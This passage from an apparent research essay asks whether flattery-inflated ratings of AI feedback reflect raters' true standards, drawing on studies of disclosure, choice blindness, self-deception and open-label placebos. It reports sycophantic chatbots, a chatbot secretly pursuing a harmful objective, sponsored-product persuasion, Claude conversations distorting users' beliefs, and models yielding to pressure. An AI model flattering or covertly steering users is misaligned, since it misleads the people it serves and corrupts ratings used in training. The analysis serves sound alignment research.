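| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Of these measures, the quality score is the closest to the ratings that developers use in training. Its drop of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen person who saw the fullest warning would have given a lower score than one who saw no banner about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Part of the drop may also have come from the sentence about harm, which gave participants a new reason to dislike the chatbot rather than information about how their own rating arose.

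The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot less, but did not reliably change the opinion it had encouraged, that they were in the right. A developer who showed raters such a warning would therefore get slightly more sceptical ratings from people who still believed much of the flattery. Those beliefs could still affect the ratings, because someone who remains convinced that they behaved well will probably think an answer saying so is accurate.

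The two explicit warnings may still have produced a small but worthwhile reduction in people's belief that they were right. Before the experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues chose d = 0.15 as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the 95% confidence intervals for these warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The evidence is clearer for willingness to repair the conflict, where the interval for the fullest warning stops at +0.09, below that threshold.

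The experiment also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence the warnings removed, because everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Calculating that share, W, would require a group that talked to a more even-handed chatbot, like the comparison group in the earlier live chats by Cheng and colleagues.

The experiment also didn't run the endorsement test. The warning was about what the chatbot might do to anyone, and it appeared on the screen before participants had formed the judgments that the researchers measured. The researchers explained only at the end that they had assigned the chatbot's supportive attitude and that it wasn't an actual judgment of the participant's behaviour. That explanation is much closer to the information the test requires, but they took no ratings afterwards, so they couldn't see how many people would have changed their answers.

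### Disclosures that changed more

Other disclosures have had larger effects. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. For some of them, an interface called DISARM labelled manipulative tactics such as flattery as they appeared, highlighted the relevant words and explained what hidden aim they might serve. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of participants without the interface. They also thought the chatbot's advice was more biased.

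Smith and colleagues' interface, DISARM, was far more specific than a general banner. In interviews about an earlier version, one participant said the labels helped because they had felt the chatbot pushing them but hadn't known how. However, specificity may not fully explain why the results differed from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. DISARM exposed a chatbot that was working against the user, which is a strong reason to stop listening. Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot took the user's side, and many people would like to keep believing they were right.

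*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a simpler disclosure, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them, also reduced its persuasive effect, by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. Only 79% of the people who saw the disclosure could correctly recall it, and the estimated reduction among those who took it in was 8.6 points. When a disclosure seems to fail, part of the reason may be that some people never noticed it.

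Most of these experiments gave the disclosure before people decided. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to the endorsement test by letting people revise a real decision afterwards. They secretly marked a fifth of a set of e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose one through either an ordinary search page or a chatbot. When the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used the search page.

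Participants then decided whether to keep their book or take a dollar. Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, told them which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the three conditions where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Between 30 and 39% had kept their book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their mind.

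Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. That is true of the books, but it doesn't mean that people approved of the persuasion, because someone could think the chatbot should not have steered them and still prefer the book to a dollar. Letting participants exchange the book for another one from the catalogue would have been more informative. As it was, the participants who kept their book resemble the writer who keeps the 6 because the advice is excellent, not because the compliment should count.

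Some of the people who gave up their books may have disowned the influence, while others may just have been annoyed. The share who kept their books also fell by 3 points in a condition where the chatbot only listed sponsored books first. That ordering had influenced few choices, so some people were probably reacting to the disclosure itself. But anger at secrecy can't fully explain these decisions, because the share still fell by 5 points in a persuasion condition where participants had been warned in advance and had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout.

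### Why a known influence persists

Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard showed in 1975 that people can hold on to a belief after learning that its basis was false. They asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Then they explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, regardless of performance. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than participants given low scores rated theirs.

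One explanation is that people think of reasons for their score, such as always having been perceptive, and these reasons remain after the score is withdrawn. A compliment could work the same way. A writer told they have a gift for dialogue may recall their best lines, and will still have those lines in mind after learning that the assistant praises everyone.

These participants can hardly have approved of letting invented scores shape their view of themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that an influence can persist even when people don't endorse it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard also found that participants' false impressions generally disappeared when the researchers explained that such beliefs tend to survive. A developer could similarly tell the writer that the compliment raised the score and that people often go on believing a compliment after learning where it came from.

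In a 1994 review, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what people need to correct an unwanted influence. They have to be aware of it, want to correct for it, know its direction and rough size, and have enough control over their thinking to make the adjustment. Suppose the writer wants the compliment to count for nothing but guesses that it added one point when it added two. They lower the 6 to a 5. Another writer who guesses three points lowers the 6 to a 3. Both writers reject the compliment's whole effect, and their scores differ only because they guessed differently.

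People tend to think that persuasion works on others and not on themselves. In a 2002 study, Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to recognise advertisements that used bogus experts. The training produced the most resistance when the researchers showed students that they had just found such an advertisement convincing. Just telling them that they were vulnerable was much less effective.

This may be one reason why general warnings about chatbots achieve so little. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that sycophancy may work through feelings of being understood, which their warnings didn't change. The same problem affects the disclosure a developer can honestly give. "Reviews with compliments score two points higher on average" describes a group, so each writer can believe that the others account for the average.

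### Telling persistence from endorsement

If an influence persists after people are told about it, that is therefore not enough to show that they endorse it. They may disapprove of it but be unable to correct for it, or they may not believe it affected them.

People may also approve of the influence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some people who lost motivation and began to doubt their work after realising that ChatGPT had been flattering them. But other users valued its validation, and some compared it to established principles of psychotherapy. If these other users were told that validation had raised their ratings and still rated the assistant highly, their ratings would be a reasonable expression of what they want from an assistant.

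Suppose three writers learn that a compliment probably added two points to their rating of a review, and all three leave the rating at 6. The first thinks praise should count for nothing, but still can't see the advice as worth only a 4. The second also thinks praise should count for nothing, but is sure the compliment didn't affect them. The third thinks encouragement deserves two points. W is 0 for all three, although only the third endorses the effect.

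Two extra questions would tell the three writers apart. Asked "How many points should a compliment like this add to a review?", the third writer would say two and the others would say none. Asked "How many points do you think it added to yours?", the first would say about two and the second would say none. The answers also show whether a writer who lowers a score from 6 to 5 meant to remove only half of the compliment's effect.

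A writer who has reread the review and now thinks the advice alone deserves a 6 would answer the questions the same way as the first writer, who is still influenced by the compliment. Writers may not know which case they are in, since advice that seems better because of a compliment just seems like good advice. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to see how other writers rate the same advice without the compliment. If they give it a 4 even after a second reading, the compliment is probably still adding two points. The developer should then treat those points as disowned, even though the writer never took them back.

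## Endorsement caused by the influence itself

Suppose a writer gives a review a 6, learns that a compliment probably added two points, and keeps the rating, saying that encouragement deserves two points. The compliment may have caused this apparent endorsement as well as the original rating. This possibility threatens the premise that what an informed rater would stand by reveals the rater's own standards.

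Endorsement is good evidence that a person already held a standard only if people who lack the standard would usually answer differently. Suppose half of all writers think, before anyone flatters them, that encouragement should count. After a compliment and an honest disclosure, 90% of these writers endorse the compliment's effect. If only 20% of the other writers endorse it, a writer who does so has an 82% chance of having already held this view. If the compliment leads 80% of the others to endorse its effect, that chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% a developer could have assumed without asking anyone.

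### Flattery that survives its own disclosure

In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman objects to Young that conditioning might be strong enough to control what people identify with even after they learn where their desires came from. Checking that a desire fits the person's other values wouldn't help, because brainwashers could give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, which the victim might keep developing for a lifetime.

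An assistant's compliments are much milder than brainwashing, but they may still be enough to make a writer stand by a rating they raised by two points. Flattery could do this by improving the writer's opinion of their own judgment. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after talking with agreeable models. Someone who now thinks of themselves as perceptive may find it hard to believe that a compliment fooled them.

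Flattery can also improve the writer's opinion of the flatterer, as it did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A writer who trusts the assistant's integrity could learn that it praises nearly everyone and still think it meant its praise of their dialogue. None of these experiments had people reconsider a rating after learning how it arose. They show only that flattery changes opinions people would rely on when reconsidering.

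Over a longer period, flattery might change people's standards. After a year of compliments, a writer may sincerely think that feedback without praise is rude. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. If so, checking whether a system satisfies the preferences people express can't show whether it respects their agency or shapes what they want.

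A similar problem comes up in the debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forbidding any option. One proposed criterion is that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein about Thomas, a patient deciding whether to have an operation. Thomas will be happy with his decision whichever way the doctor steers him, so both nudges meet the criterion. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) accept that the criterion gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions.

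A single compliment is unlikely to change a writer much, but years of feedback might. The same writer could come to endorse praise after a year with a flattering assistant, or bluntness after a year with a blunt one. Both kinds of feedback would then pass the endorsement test, and a developer could get the verdict it wanted by choosing which assistant the writer used first.

### Reasons for answers that people never gave

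Even careful reflection may not expose this kind of influence. Experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their answer, suggest that reflection can create an attitude instead of checking an existing one.

For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) recruited 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some participants rated general principles, and others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether to forbid large-scale government surveillance of email. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing opposite versions underneath. Someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it. The researchers then asked participants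 to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

Participants noticed slightly under half of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Three judges who didn't know the original answers rated the participants' arguments, and by their ratings 53% of participants argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Indifference alone doesn't explain this, because the accepted reversals moved answers by an average of 4.4 points, and participants missed 31% of reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

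A writer who has to explain a score of 6 beside a review may similarly infer from it what they must have thought, and then give reasons as if they had held them all along.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether giving such reasons changes people's attitudes. Participants marked their agreement with 12 political statements on a tablet, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then went over four of their answers with an experimenter, after the software had secretly moved two to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say how far they agreed, while the other half also had to explain why. All could change any answer they thought was wrong. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

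In an experiment with 140 people and a repeat with 232, participants corrected about half of the false answers. When they accepted one, their attitude moved towards it. Across the two experiments, the shift a few minutes later was about 20 points for people who had only read out the answer and about 30 for people who had given reasons for it. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points.

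When people accepted a false answer, the length of the explanation made no detectable difference. But when people eventually corrected a false answer, their attitudes moved further towards it the longer they had spent on it. Strandberg and colleagues suspect that these people had started to argue for the false answer before backing out. This complicates the endorsement test, which requires that raters have time to think. Asking the writer to explain why a review deserves a 6 could strengthen their belief that it does.

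Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same kind of trick with ratings of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled it as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. But people invented a preference less often than this figure suggests, because only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, and 34.5% fitted the answer the person had really chosen, so in at least a third of cases people still seemed to be defending their own choice. The page showed only one answer, whereas real rating platforms often show both.

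In all these studies the experimenters gave people false information, while the endorsement test requires telling them the truth. Hall and colleagues explained the trick at the end but reported no ratings after that. The experiments therefore show that reflection can produce an attitude and reasons for it, but not that the attitude persists after people are told how it arose. The older experiment with invented scores for judging suicide notes suggests that some false beliefs do persist after people learn the truth.

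Choice blindness also has limits. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran an online version before Argentina's 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). Participants let 55% of 4,848 reversed answers stand, but they were less confident in the reversed answers, even those they didn't correct. After the researchers told participants that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed, only 5% changed how they intended to vote, compared with 3.9% in a control group.

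The procedure also affects how often people correct reversed answers. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the reversals on a paper survey and 41% on a computer, possibly because people suspect a computer of malfunctioning more readily than they expect a paper survey to change.

Firm commitments such as voting intentions seem hard to shift in this way, so the danger is probably greatest where people's standards are weak. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings don't express a settled preference. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

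If a writer has never considered how much encouragement should matter, their endorsement can't reveal a standard they already held, because they can only create one as they reflect. People form many of their values by thinking about a question for the first time, and those values are still their own. But forming a standard this way is a problem when the compliment determines what they conclude.

### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

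In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for real conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Beliefs were at risk when, for example, a user suspected that relatives were spying on them and Claude emphatically agreed. Value judgments were at risk when a user let Claude decide whether a partner was a bad person, and actions were at risk when a user sent a romantic message exactly as Claude had written it. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk to beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

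The researchers also had an AI model classify a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these distortions received a thumbs up more often than average. When there were signs that a distortion had actually happened, approval was well below average if it had affected users' value judgments or actions, but still above average if users had adopted false beliefs.

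This is roughly what one would expect if an influence can lead people to approve of it. Users who sent a message and damaged a relationship could judge Claude's help by the result, and many wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe in a conspiracy judged the conversation by that belief, so it still seemed to have helped them. Anthropic's summary of the research quotes such users: "you've opened my eyes". Similarly, a writer who now believes they have a rare gift for dialogue will think a review that praised this gift was perceptive.

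But part of the pattern follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They treated expressions of regret as one sign that a user's actions or value judgments had become distorted, so these users' low ratings are unsurprising. Nobody told the users with false beliefs how those beliefs had arisen, so their continued approval wasn't an informed endorsement.

The data are observational, so they don't show what caused the approval. Users rated whole conversations, and no one collected their ratings of alternative answers. Anthropic says that people who leave feedback may differ from other users, and that they probably leave it more often after very good or very bad conversations. The low approval of distorted value judgments comes only from the feedback sample, since Sharma and colleagues found no completed cases of that kind in the December sample.

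Users' approval doesn't automatically carry over into training either. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, which could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They then had a reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were. The reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, didn't strongly prefer disempowering ones, but it didn't reliably reject them.

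### Making the endorsement independent

The obvious repair is Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence, which would discount any endorsement that the compliment had produced.

Taken literally, a rule against counting endorsements that the influence helped to cause would exclude legitimate ones. If a review explains why the first page is dull, the explanation changes the writer's rating and also makes them glad that it did. A teacher who shows a pupil how to recognise stilted dialogue creates the standard by which the pupil later approves of the teaching.

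The writer can check the explanation by rereading the first page, and would have rejected the criticism if the page had been lively. The compliment, however, might have produced the same endorsement even if encouragement deserved no points. A better requirement is therefore that the influence must not produce the endorsement in a way that would work just as well without a good reason. This requirement is easy to apply to arguments but hard to apply to encouragement, because on the constitutive view the writer has no separate fact to check.

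Requiring procedural independence also leads to a regress. To find out whether the compliment distorted the writer's endorsement, a developer could say, "The compliment may have made you more favourable to compliments. Do you still stand by your answer?" But the compliment may also have affected the reply to this question, and to any question about that reply.

Christman's requirement that self-reflection be uninhibited may not stop the regress, because a flattered writer can still reflect freely, and enjoy reflecting, on how right the assistant was. Vice argues more generally that people can meet both of Dworkin's conditions, identification and procedural independence, without being autonomous.

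Comparing groups of writers stops the regress better than asking more questions. Suppose 70% of writers who received a compliment say that compliments deserve two points, but only 40% of similar writers who received plain feedback agree. The compliment then probably produced about three in seven of the endorsements in the flattered group. This finding about causes doesn't depend on anyone endorsing it. But the comparison doesn't show which writers would have answered differently without the compliment. It also doesn't show what the writers would think if nobody had ever flattered them, because those who received plain feedback may have had years of compliments from other assistants.

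### Asking earlier, later or somebody else

Before the writer receives a compliment, a developer could ask them whether compliments should count. The compliment then can't have caused the answer. But this also rules out some real learning. A writer who expects to want only blunt criticism may discover from their first encouraging review that encouragement helps them revise.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define good behaviour for an AI system that can change people's preferences. Each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Always siding with the earlier writer would be too cautious in this example.

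The regress now goes back through the writer's past. If last year's compliments shaped the writer's answer, the developer needs to know what the writer would have said two years ago, but teachers and parents had influenced the writer before then. Far enough back, the writer had no opinion about feedback on short stories, since, as Christman remarks, nobody begins life with a fully formed will.

Waiting avoids some of these difficulties, and it should work well for moods, because a sunny afternoon is unlikely to affect the writer a month later. The effect of flattery may last longer. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, about half of the shift remained after a week among people who had only read out a false answer, and about two thirds among those who had defended it. In Chan and Sengupta's department store study, people's liking for the store also seemed to outlast their criticism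 of it. A delay could therefore weaken the writer's doubts before it weakens the effect of the compliment.

It is also unclear how long to wait. A writer who still endorses the effect after a week might not after a year, and the assistant may keep complimenting them in the meantime. Sharma and colleagues compare this kind of change to losing oneself in a relationship, which people may recognise only years later.

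An outside reviewer who hadn't received the compliment could check whether the advice was good, and might notice that the writer was still defending the assistant out of gratitude. But if the reviewer decides how much encouragement should matter to the writer, the reviewer's standards replace the writer's. Reviewers can also be influenced, so someone would need to check their judgments too.

Using an AI model as the reviewer doesn't solve this problem. Wu had fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. But when the experimenter described the choice correctly and urged them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may give in less often, but a developer would need to test that, especially if ratings from flattered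 users had helped train the reviewer.

These methods are more useful together because they fail for different reasons. Suppose a writer says before the compliment that encouragement should count and says so again a month later, and most similar writers who received plain feedback agree. A single compliment couldn't explain all of these answers, though flattery in general still could. The developer would have fairly good evidence of the writer's standard, but much of it wouldn't come from the writer's verdict after disclosure. The premise is therefore defensible only in a weaker form: an informed endorsement reveals a rater's standards if the rater would have given the same verdict without the influence.

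### Sound ratings that people disown

Disclosure can also lead people to give up ratings that were right, because few people like to hear that a compliment swayed them. A writer who rated some advice a 6 may lower it to a 4 to prove that flattery doesn't work on them, even though rereading the advice would have shown that it deserved a 6 without the compliment.

Every rating has causes, and many of them can sound like reasons to distrust it. A developer could truthfully tell a bereaved reader that grief raised their score for a condolence note. The reader might then withdraw the score as merely emotional, although their grief is part of what makes them a suitable judge. A cause is a reason for doubt if it would have produced the same rating however good or bad the answer was. A tired rater who gives everything a 5 has reason to doubt their scores, but the bereaved reader does not if they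 would have given a cold, formulaic note a low score.

People can also wrongly disown low ratings. If a developer told participants in the study by Naveed and Fain that they had marked down the objective assistant because it disagreed with them, some might raise their scores out of embarrassment, even if it had spoken to them disrespectfully.

There is some indirect evidence that people overreact to disclosures. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the list order influenced few choices, but some people gave up their book after learning about it, perhaps because they blamed the order for a choice they would have made anyway.

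Researchers can make the same mistake about other people's attitudes. Hall and colleagues resist the suggestion that an attitude isn't real if the person holding it doesn't notice when it has been reversed, because this would imply that half the Swedish population had no articulated views on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also suggest that flexibility about hard questions may be good.

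The results from Strandberg and colleagues support their caution. In the first experiment, the answers the software left alone had moved by an average of only about two points on a 100-point scale after a week. The same people who could defend a false answer also had fairly stable views when nobody interfered. A writer who learns that a compliment could have led them to give a review a 6 shouldn't conclude that they have no standards for judging reviews.

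The wording of a disclosure could push raters towards either error. "The assistant flattered you, which raised your score" and "The assistant encouraged you, which raised your score" may describe the same two-point increase. Without saying anything false, a developer could influence which ratings people endorse by using the harsher wording for ratings it dislikes and the kinder wording for the rest. The disclosure should therefore describe similar influences in the same neutral terms. It should also tell the writer whether the assistant gives such compliments to weak stories too, because that would be a better reason to doubt the 6 than the fact that a compliment helped cause it.

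## Knowingly wanted flattery and self-deception

Some people want flattery and ask for it. Suppose a novelist has ten days to finish a draft and is close to giving up. They tell an assistant to praise whatever they write. Each evening they paste in the day's pages, and the assistant calls the writing gripping and suggests where the next scene might go. The novelist rates these replies 7 out of 7, but would give the same suggestions a 4 without the praise.

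The praise easily passes the endorsement test. If a developer explains that the praise added three points to the rating, the novelist will answer that it was meant to. The novelist also wanted the praise before the assistant had praised any pages, so that week's praise can't have produced the endorsement. But by the tenth evening, the novelist may believe that dull pages are gripping.

Suppose a patient asks an assistant to explain a scan report and prefers the most hopeful reading. Or suppose a son pastes in his late mother's last letters and asks whether she had forgiven him for a quarrel. The letters are angry to the end, but the assistant tells him they show forgiveness, and he wants to go on believing it. If the patient and the son stand by their high ratings, the influence passes the test in both cases, which seems too lenient.

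### Comfort without a false claim

Part of what these people want is harmless. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise, which evaluates a person or their work positively, from encouragement, which motivates someone without evaluating anything, as in "Keep trying." Validation only acknowledges a feeling or a point of view, as in "That sounds frustrating." An assistant could urge the novelist to write one more page every evening without giving an opinion of the last one. If this earned the three extra points, it would do so without deceiving the novelist.

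The patient may not want a falsehood either. "Three in ten people with this result are alive after five years" sounds more hopeful than "Seven in ten have died", but both give the same survival rate. A patient who rates the hopeful wording higher is expressing a preference about tone.

Many writers also want informative praise. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), a study of an AI writing tutor called Writor, participants gave their highest ratings to the tutor's balance of praise and criticism. Its designers had tried to avoid sycophancy by tying praise to particular achievements, such as a well-structured thesis. The novelist, by contrast, has asked for praise that doesn't depend on the pages. The hard cases are those where the comfort comes from believing a claim that is false, or that the assistant would have made whether or not it was true.

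### The two puzzles of self-deception

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, including its definition. At a minimum, a self-deceived person acquires and keeps a seemingly false belief because of a wish or an emotion, despite evidence against it, and may behave in ways that suggest they partly know the truth.

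The traditional account treats self-deception as lying to oneself. A liar knows the truth and intends someone else to believe a falsehood, so a self-deceiver would have to be both the liar and the person lied to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* illustrates the difficulty with William, who believes he will be the world's next Proust. William would have to believe that he won't be, as the deceiver, and that he will be, as the deceived. The static puzzle is how anyone could believe both at once. The dynamic puzzle is how William could carry out the deception, since knowing that he was trying to fool himself would stop it from working.

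Some philosophers solve both puzzles by spreading the deception over time. An official involved in a crime might destroy the records and forge innocent diary entries, expecting to forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, the official reads the diary and sincerely believes it. Self-deceivers don't even need to forget the plan. An atheist who sets out to acquire faith may remember doing so and conclude that God used a misguided method to lead them to the truth. The novelist could likewise remember telling it to praise everything and still conclude that these pages happen to deserve the praise.

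Others instead explain self-deception by dividing the mind. Donald Davidson proposed a boundary between conflicting attitudes, so that a person's knowledge of the truth can motivate the deception while staying separate from the false belief. Critics usually object that we don't need such divisions to explain anything else.

Alfred Mele avoids the puzzles by dropping the comparison with lying. On his account, self-deceivers want something to be true, and this makes them handle the evidence in a biased way. They need not intend to deceive themselves or hold two contradictory beliefs. A mother who dreads that her daughter has learning difficulties may repeatedly misread her school reports while thinking that she is weighing them fairly. Mele adds that the bias depends on which mistake would harm the person more. For the novelist in the middle of the ten days, wrongly thinking the pages are bad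 could mean abandoning the book, while wrongly thinking they are good would do little harm. Once the draft is about to go to an editor, wrongly thinking the pages are good becomes the more harmful mistake. If Mele is right, the same novelist might be easy to fool on the fifth evening but not a month later.

Other philosophers doubt that self-deceivers hold the false belief. A student might insist that she is doing well in biology but avoid her test results and her teacher. Perhaps she believes only that she *believes* she is doing well. Similarly, the novelist might call the pages gripping but find excuses not to show them to a frank friend. Critics reply that if the student doesn't hold the false belief, nobody has been deceived.

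These disagreements matter for ratings because a developer who asks the novelist whether the pages are good may get a sincere answer that doesn't match what the novelist believes. According to Richard Holton, someone who openly admits to ignoring evidence because it would spoil a cherished belief is wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, because they make no mistake about themselves. The son is in this position if he says "I know I'm not reading those letters carefully, and I don't intend to". A ban on self-deception wouldn't exclude his rating, even though his belief about his mother is just as false.

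### Placebos that patients know are placebos

Research on placebos gives some reason to doubt the dynamic puzzle's suggestion that flattery should stop working on people who know they have arranged it. Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. They gave 37 people pills from a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and told them that the pills contained no medicine. The other 43 got no pills but had similar contact with the same staff. After three weeks, 59% of those taking placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

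Most patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about what was in the pills, 22 said sugar, flour, calcium or nothing, and only one suspected a test medication. However, the staff had spent about fifteen minutes explaining that placebo effects are powerful and that the body can respond automatically. Kaptchuk and colleagues had also advertised for a "mind-body" study, which may have attracted people who were open to the idea.

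Later trials found smaller effects. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants and found an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations. At that size, a person given an open placebo would do better than someone in the comparison group about 60% of the time. The effect was 0.39 on self-reported outcomes, such as pain or distress. On objective outcomes, such as physiological measurements, it was 0.09, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Trials with an encouraging explanation like the one in 2010 showed a clear effect. Trials without one did not, but they provided only eight comparisons, and the difference could be due to chance.

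A migraine trial had similarly divided results. In *Open-Label Placebos as Adjunct for the Preventive Treatment of Migraine*, Kleine-Borgmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) gave 58 patients open placebos for three months in addition to their usual care, while 62 others had usual care alone. The placebos did not significantly reduce the number of headache days. But 46.6% of the placebo group said they had improved, compared with 24.2% of the others, and the placebo group also reported less disability. Patients recorded their headache days in diaries, so that measure was self-reported too. The placebos seem to have changed patients' overall impression of their health more than the number of headache days they recorded.

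The division between feelings and measurements may not be complete. In *Open-label placebos reduce hair cortisol concentrations and psychological distress*, Liedtke, Schaefer and Enge (2026) tested a four-week course of open-label placebos on 134 students facing oral exams, and found less distress and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair. One trial is weaker evidence than an average of many, but this one suggests that a placebo people know about can sometimes change more than what they report.

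People in all these trials knew which group they were in, so some who got pills may have reported improvement out of politeness or hope. But the results make it plausible that someone can know about an influence, approve of it and still feel its effect.

Whether this is true of flattery depends on how the flattery works. A patient can believe that a pill is inert and that taking it will help, because a pill isn't a claim. The novelist is told "These pages are gripping," which is a claim, and has no reason to believe it from an assistant that would have praised anything. Some of the effect could survive anyway. Showing somebody the day's work every evening is a ritual, and a friendly reply may be pleasant even when the novelist doesn't believe it. If the ritual adds one of the three extra points and the belief adds two, reminding the novelist of the arrangement would lower the 7 to a 5.

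### Influences that work only while nobody examines them

For some people, most of flattery's effect comes from believing it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, a study of Reddit discussions, describes users who lost motivation, including one who learned that ChatGPT's people-pleasing was by design and then gave up a project it had kept praising.

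People sometimes arrange such influences for themselves. Someone who is always late might set their watch five minutes fast. They know it is fast, but seeing the time still prompts them to leave earlier, provided they don't subtract the five minutes. They endorse the arrangement as a policy, even though it would fail if they thought about it while checking the time.

The novelist's praise may work like the watch. Suppose the novelist asks for praise on Monday and, on Thursday, a developer reminds them that the assistant would have praised anything. The pages now look doubtful, and the novelist lowers the rating from 7 to 4. Two weeks later, with the draft finished, they say that the praise was exactly what they needed and that the 7 was right. This is the reverse of persistence without endorsement, because the novelist took back the whole effect on Thursday but endorsed it before and afterwards.

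The novelist's answer on Thursday deserves less weight here. By explaining the praise that day, the developer disrupted an arrangement the novelist had made on purpose, and the drop in the rating shows only that disruption. It would be fairer to ask the novelist before or after the ten days. The son, however, made no such arrangement when he asked about some letters. If he rejects the answer after learning how the assistant produced it, he has no earlier policy that would count against his rejection.

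### Whether false confidence helps people

Someone might object that the novelist's policy is a bad one. In 1988 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that false confidence often does people good. *Adaptive value of positive illusions* explains their view that most mentally healthy people see themselves too favourably, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic about the future. Psychologists call these biases positive illusions. *The costs and benefits of positive illusions* cites the well-known findings that 94% of US professors rated themselves better than their colleagues and 80% of drivers considered themselves above average on several important characteristics.

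Figures like these suggest that many people are mistaken. Whether their mistakes help them is a separate question in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, and the evidence for a benefit is weaker. *Self‐enhancement and physical health* reports a meta-analysis by Dufner and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.18 between self-enhancement (an inflated view of oneself) and psychological health when self-enhancement was measured with people's own evaluations. With peers' evaluations, the correlation was 0.12. The larger correlation accounts for only about 3% of the differences in psychological health between people, and feeling well may cause people to think highly of themselves as much as the reverse.

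Critics of Taylor and Brown say that the benefits don't last. *Testing the Level of Social Desirability During Job Interview on White-Collar Profession* describes a study in which self-enhancers made a good impression on a group at its first meeting, but the group rated them negatively after seven weeks. In another study, observers assessed people five years before and five years after researchers measured their self-enhancement, and those who self-enhanced tended to have poor social skills and psychological maladjustment. But these studies concern people who habitually overrate themselves. The novelist wants ten days of false confidence about one draft, so a short-term benefit may be enough.

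The dispute also affects when disclosure should happen. According to *Optimism, Agency, and Success*, people are less prone to self-enhancing biases when they have more information about the judgment they are making and feel accountable for it. The endorsement test provides both, since raters learn what influenced them and are asked to answer for their scores. If the illusion is helping the novelist, running the test on Thursday could remove that benefit.

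But even if Taylor and Brown are right, a benefit to the novelist isn't evidence about the pages, any more than consent is.

### What people say they want and what they choose

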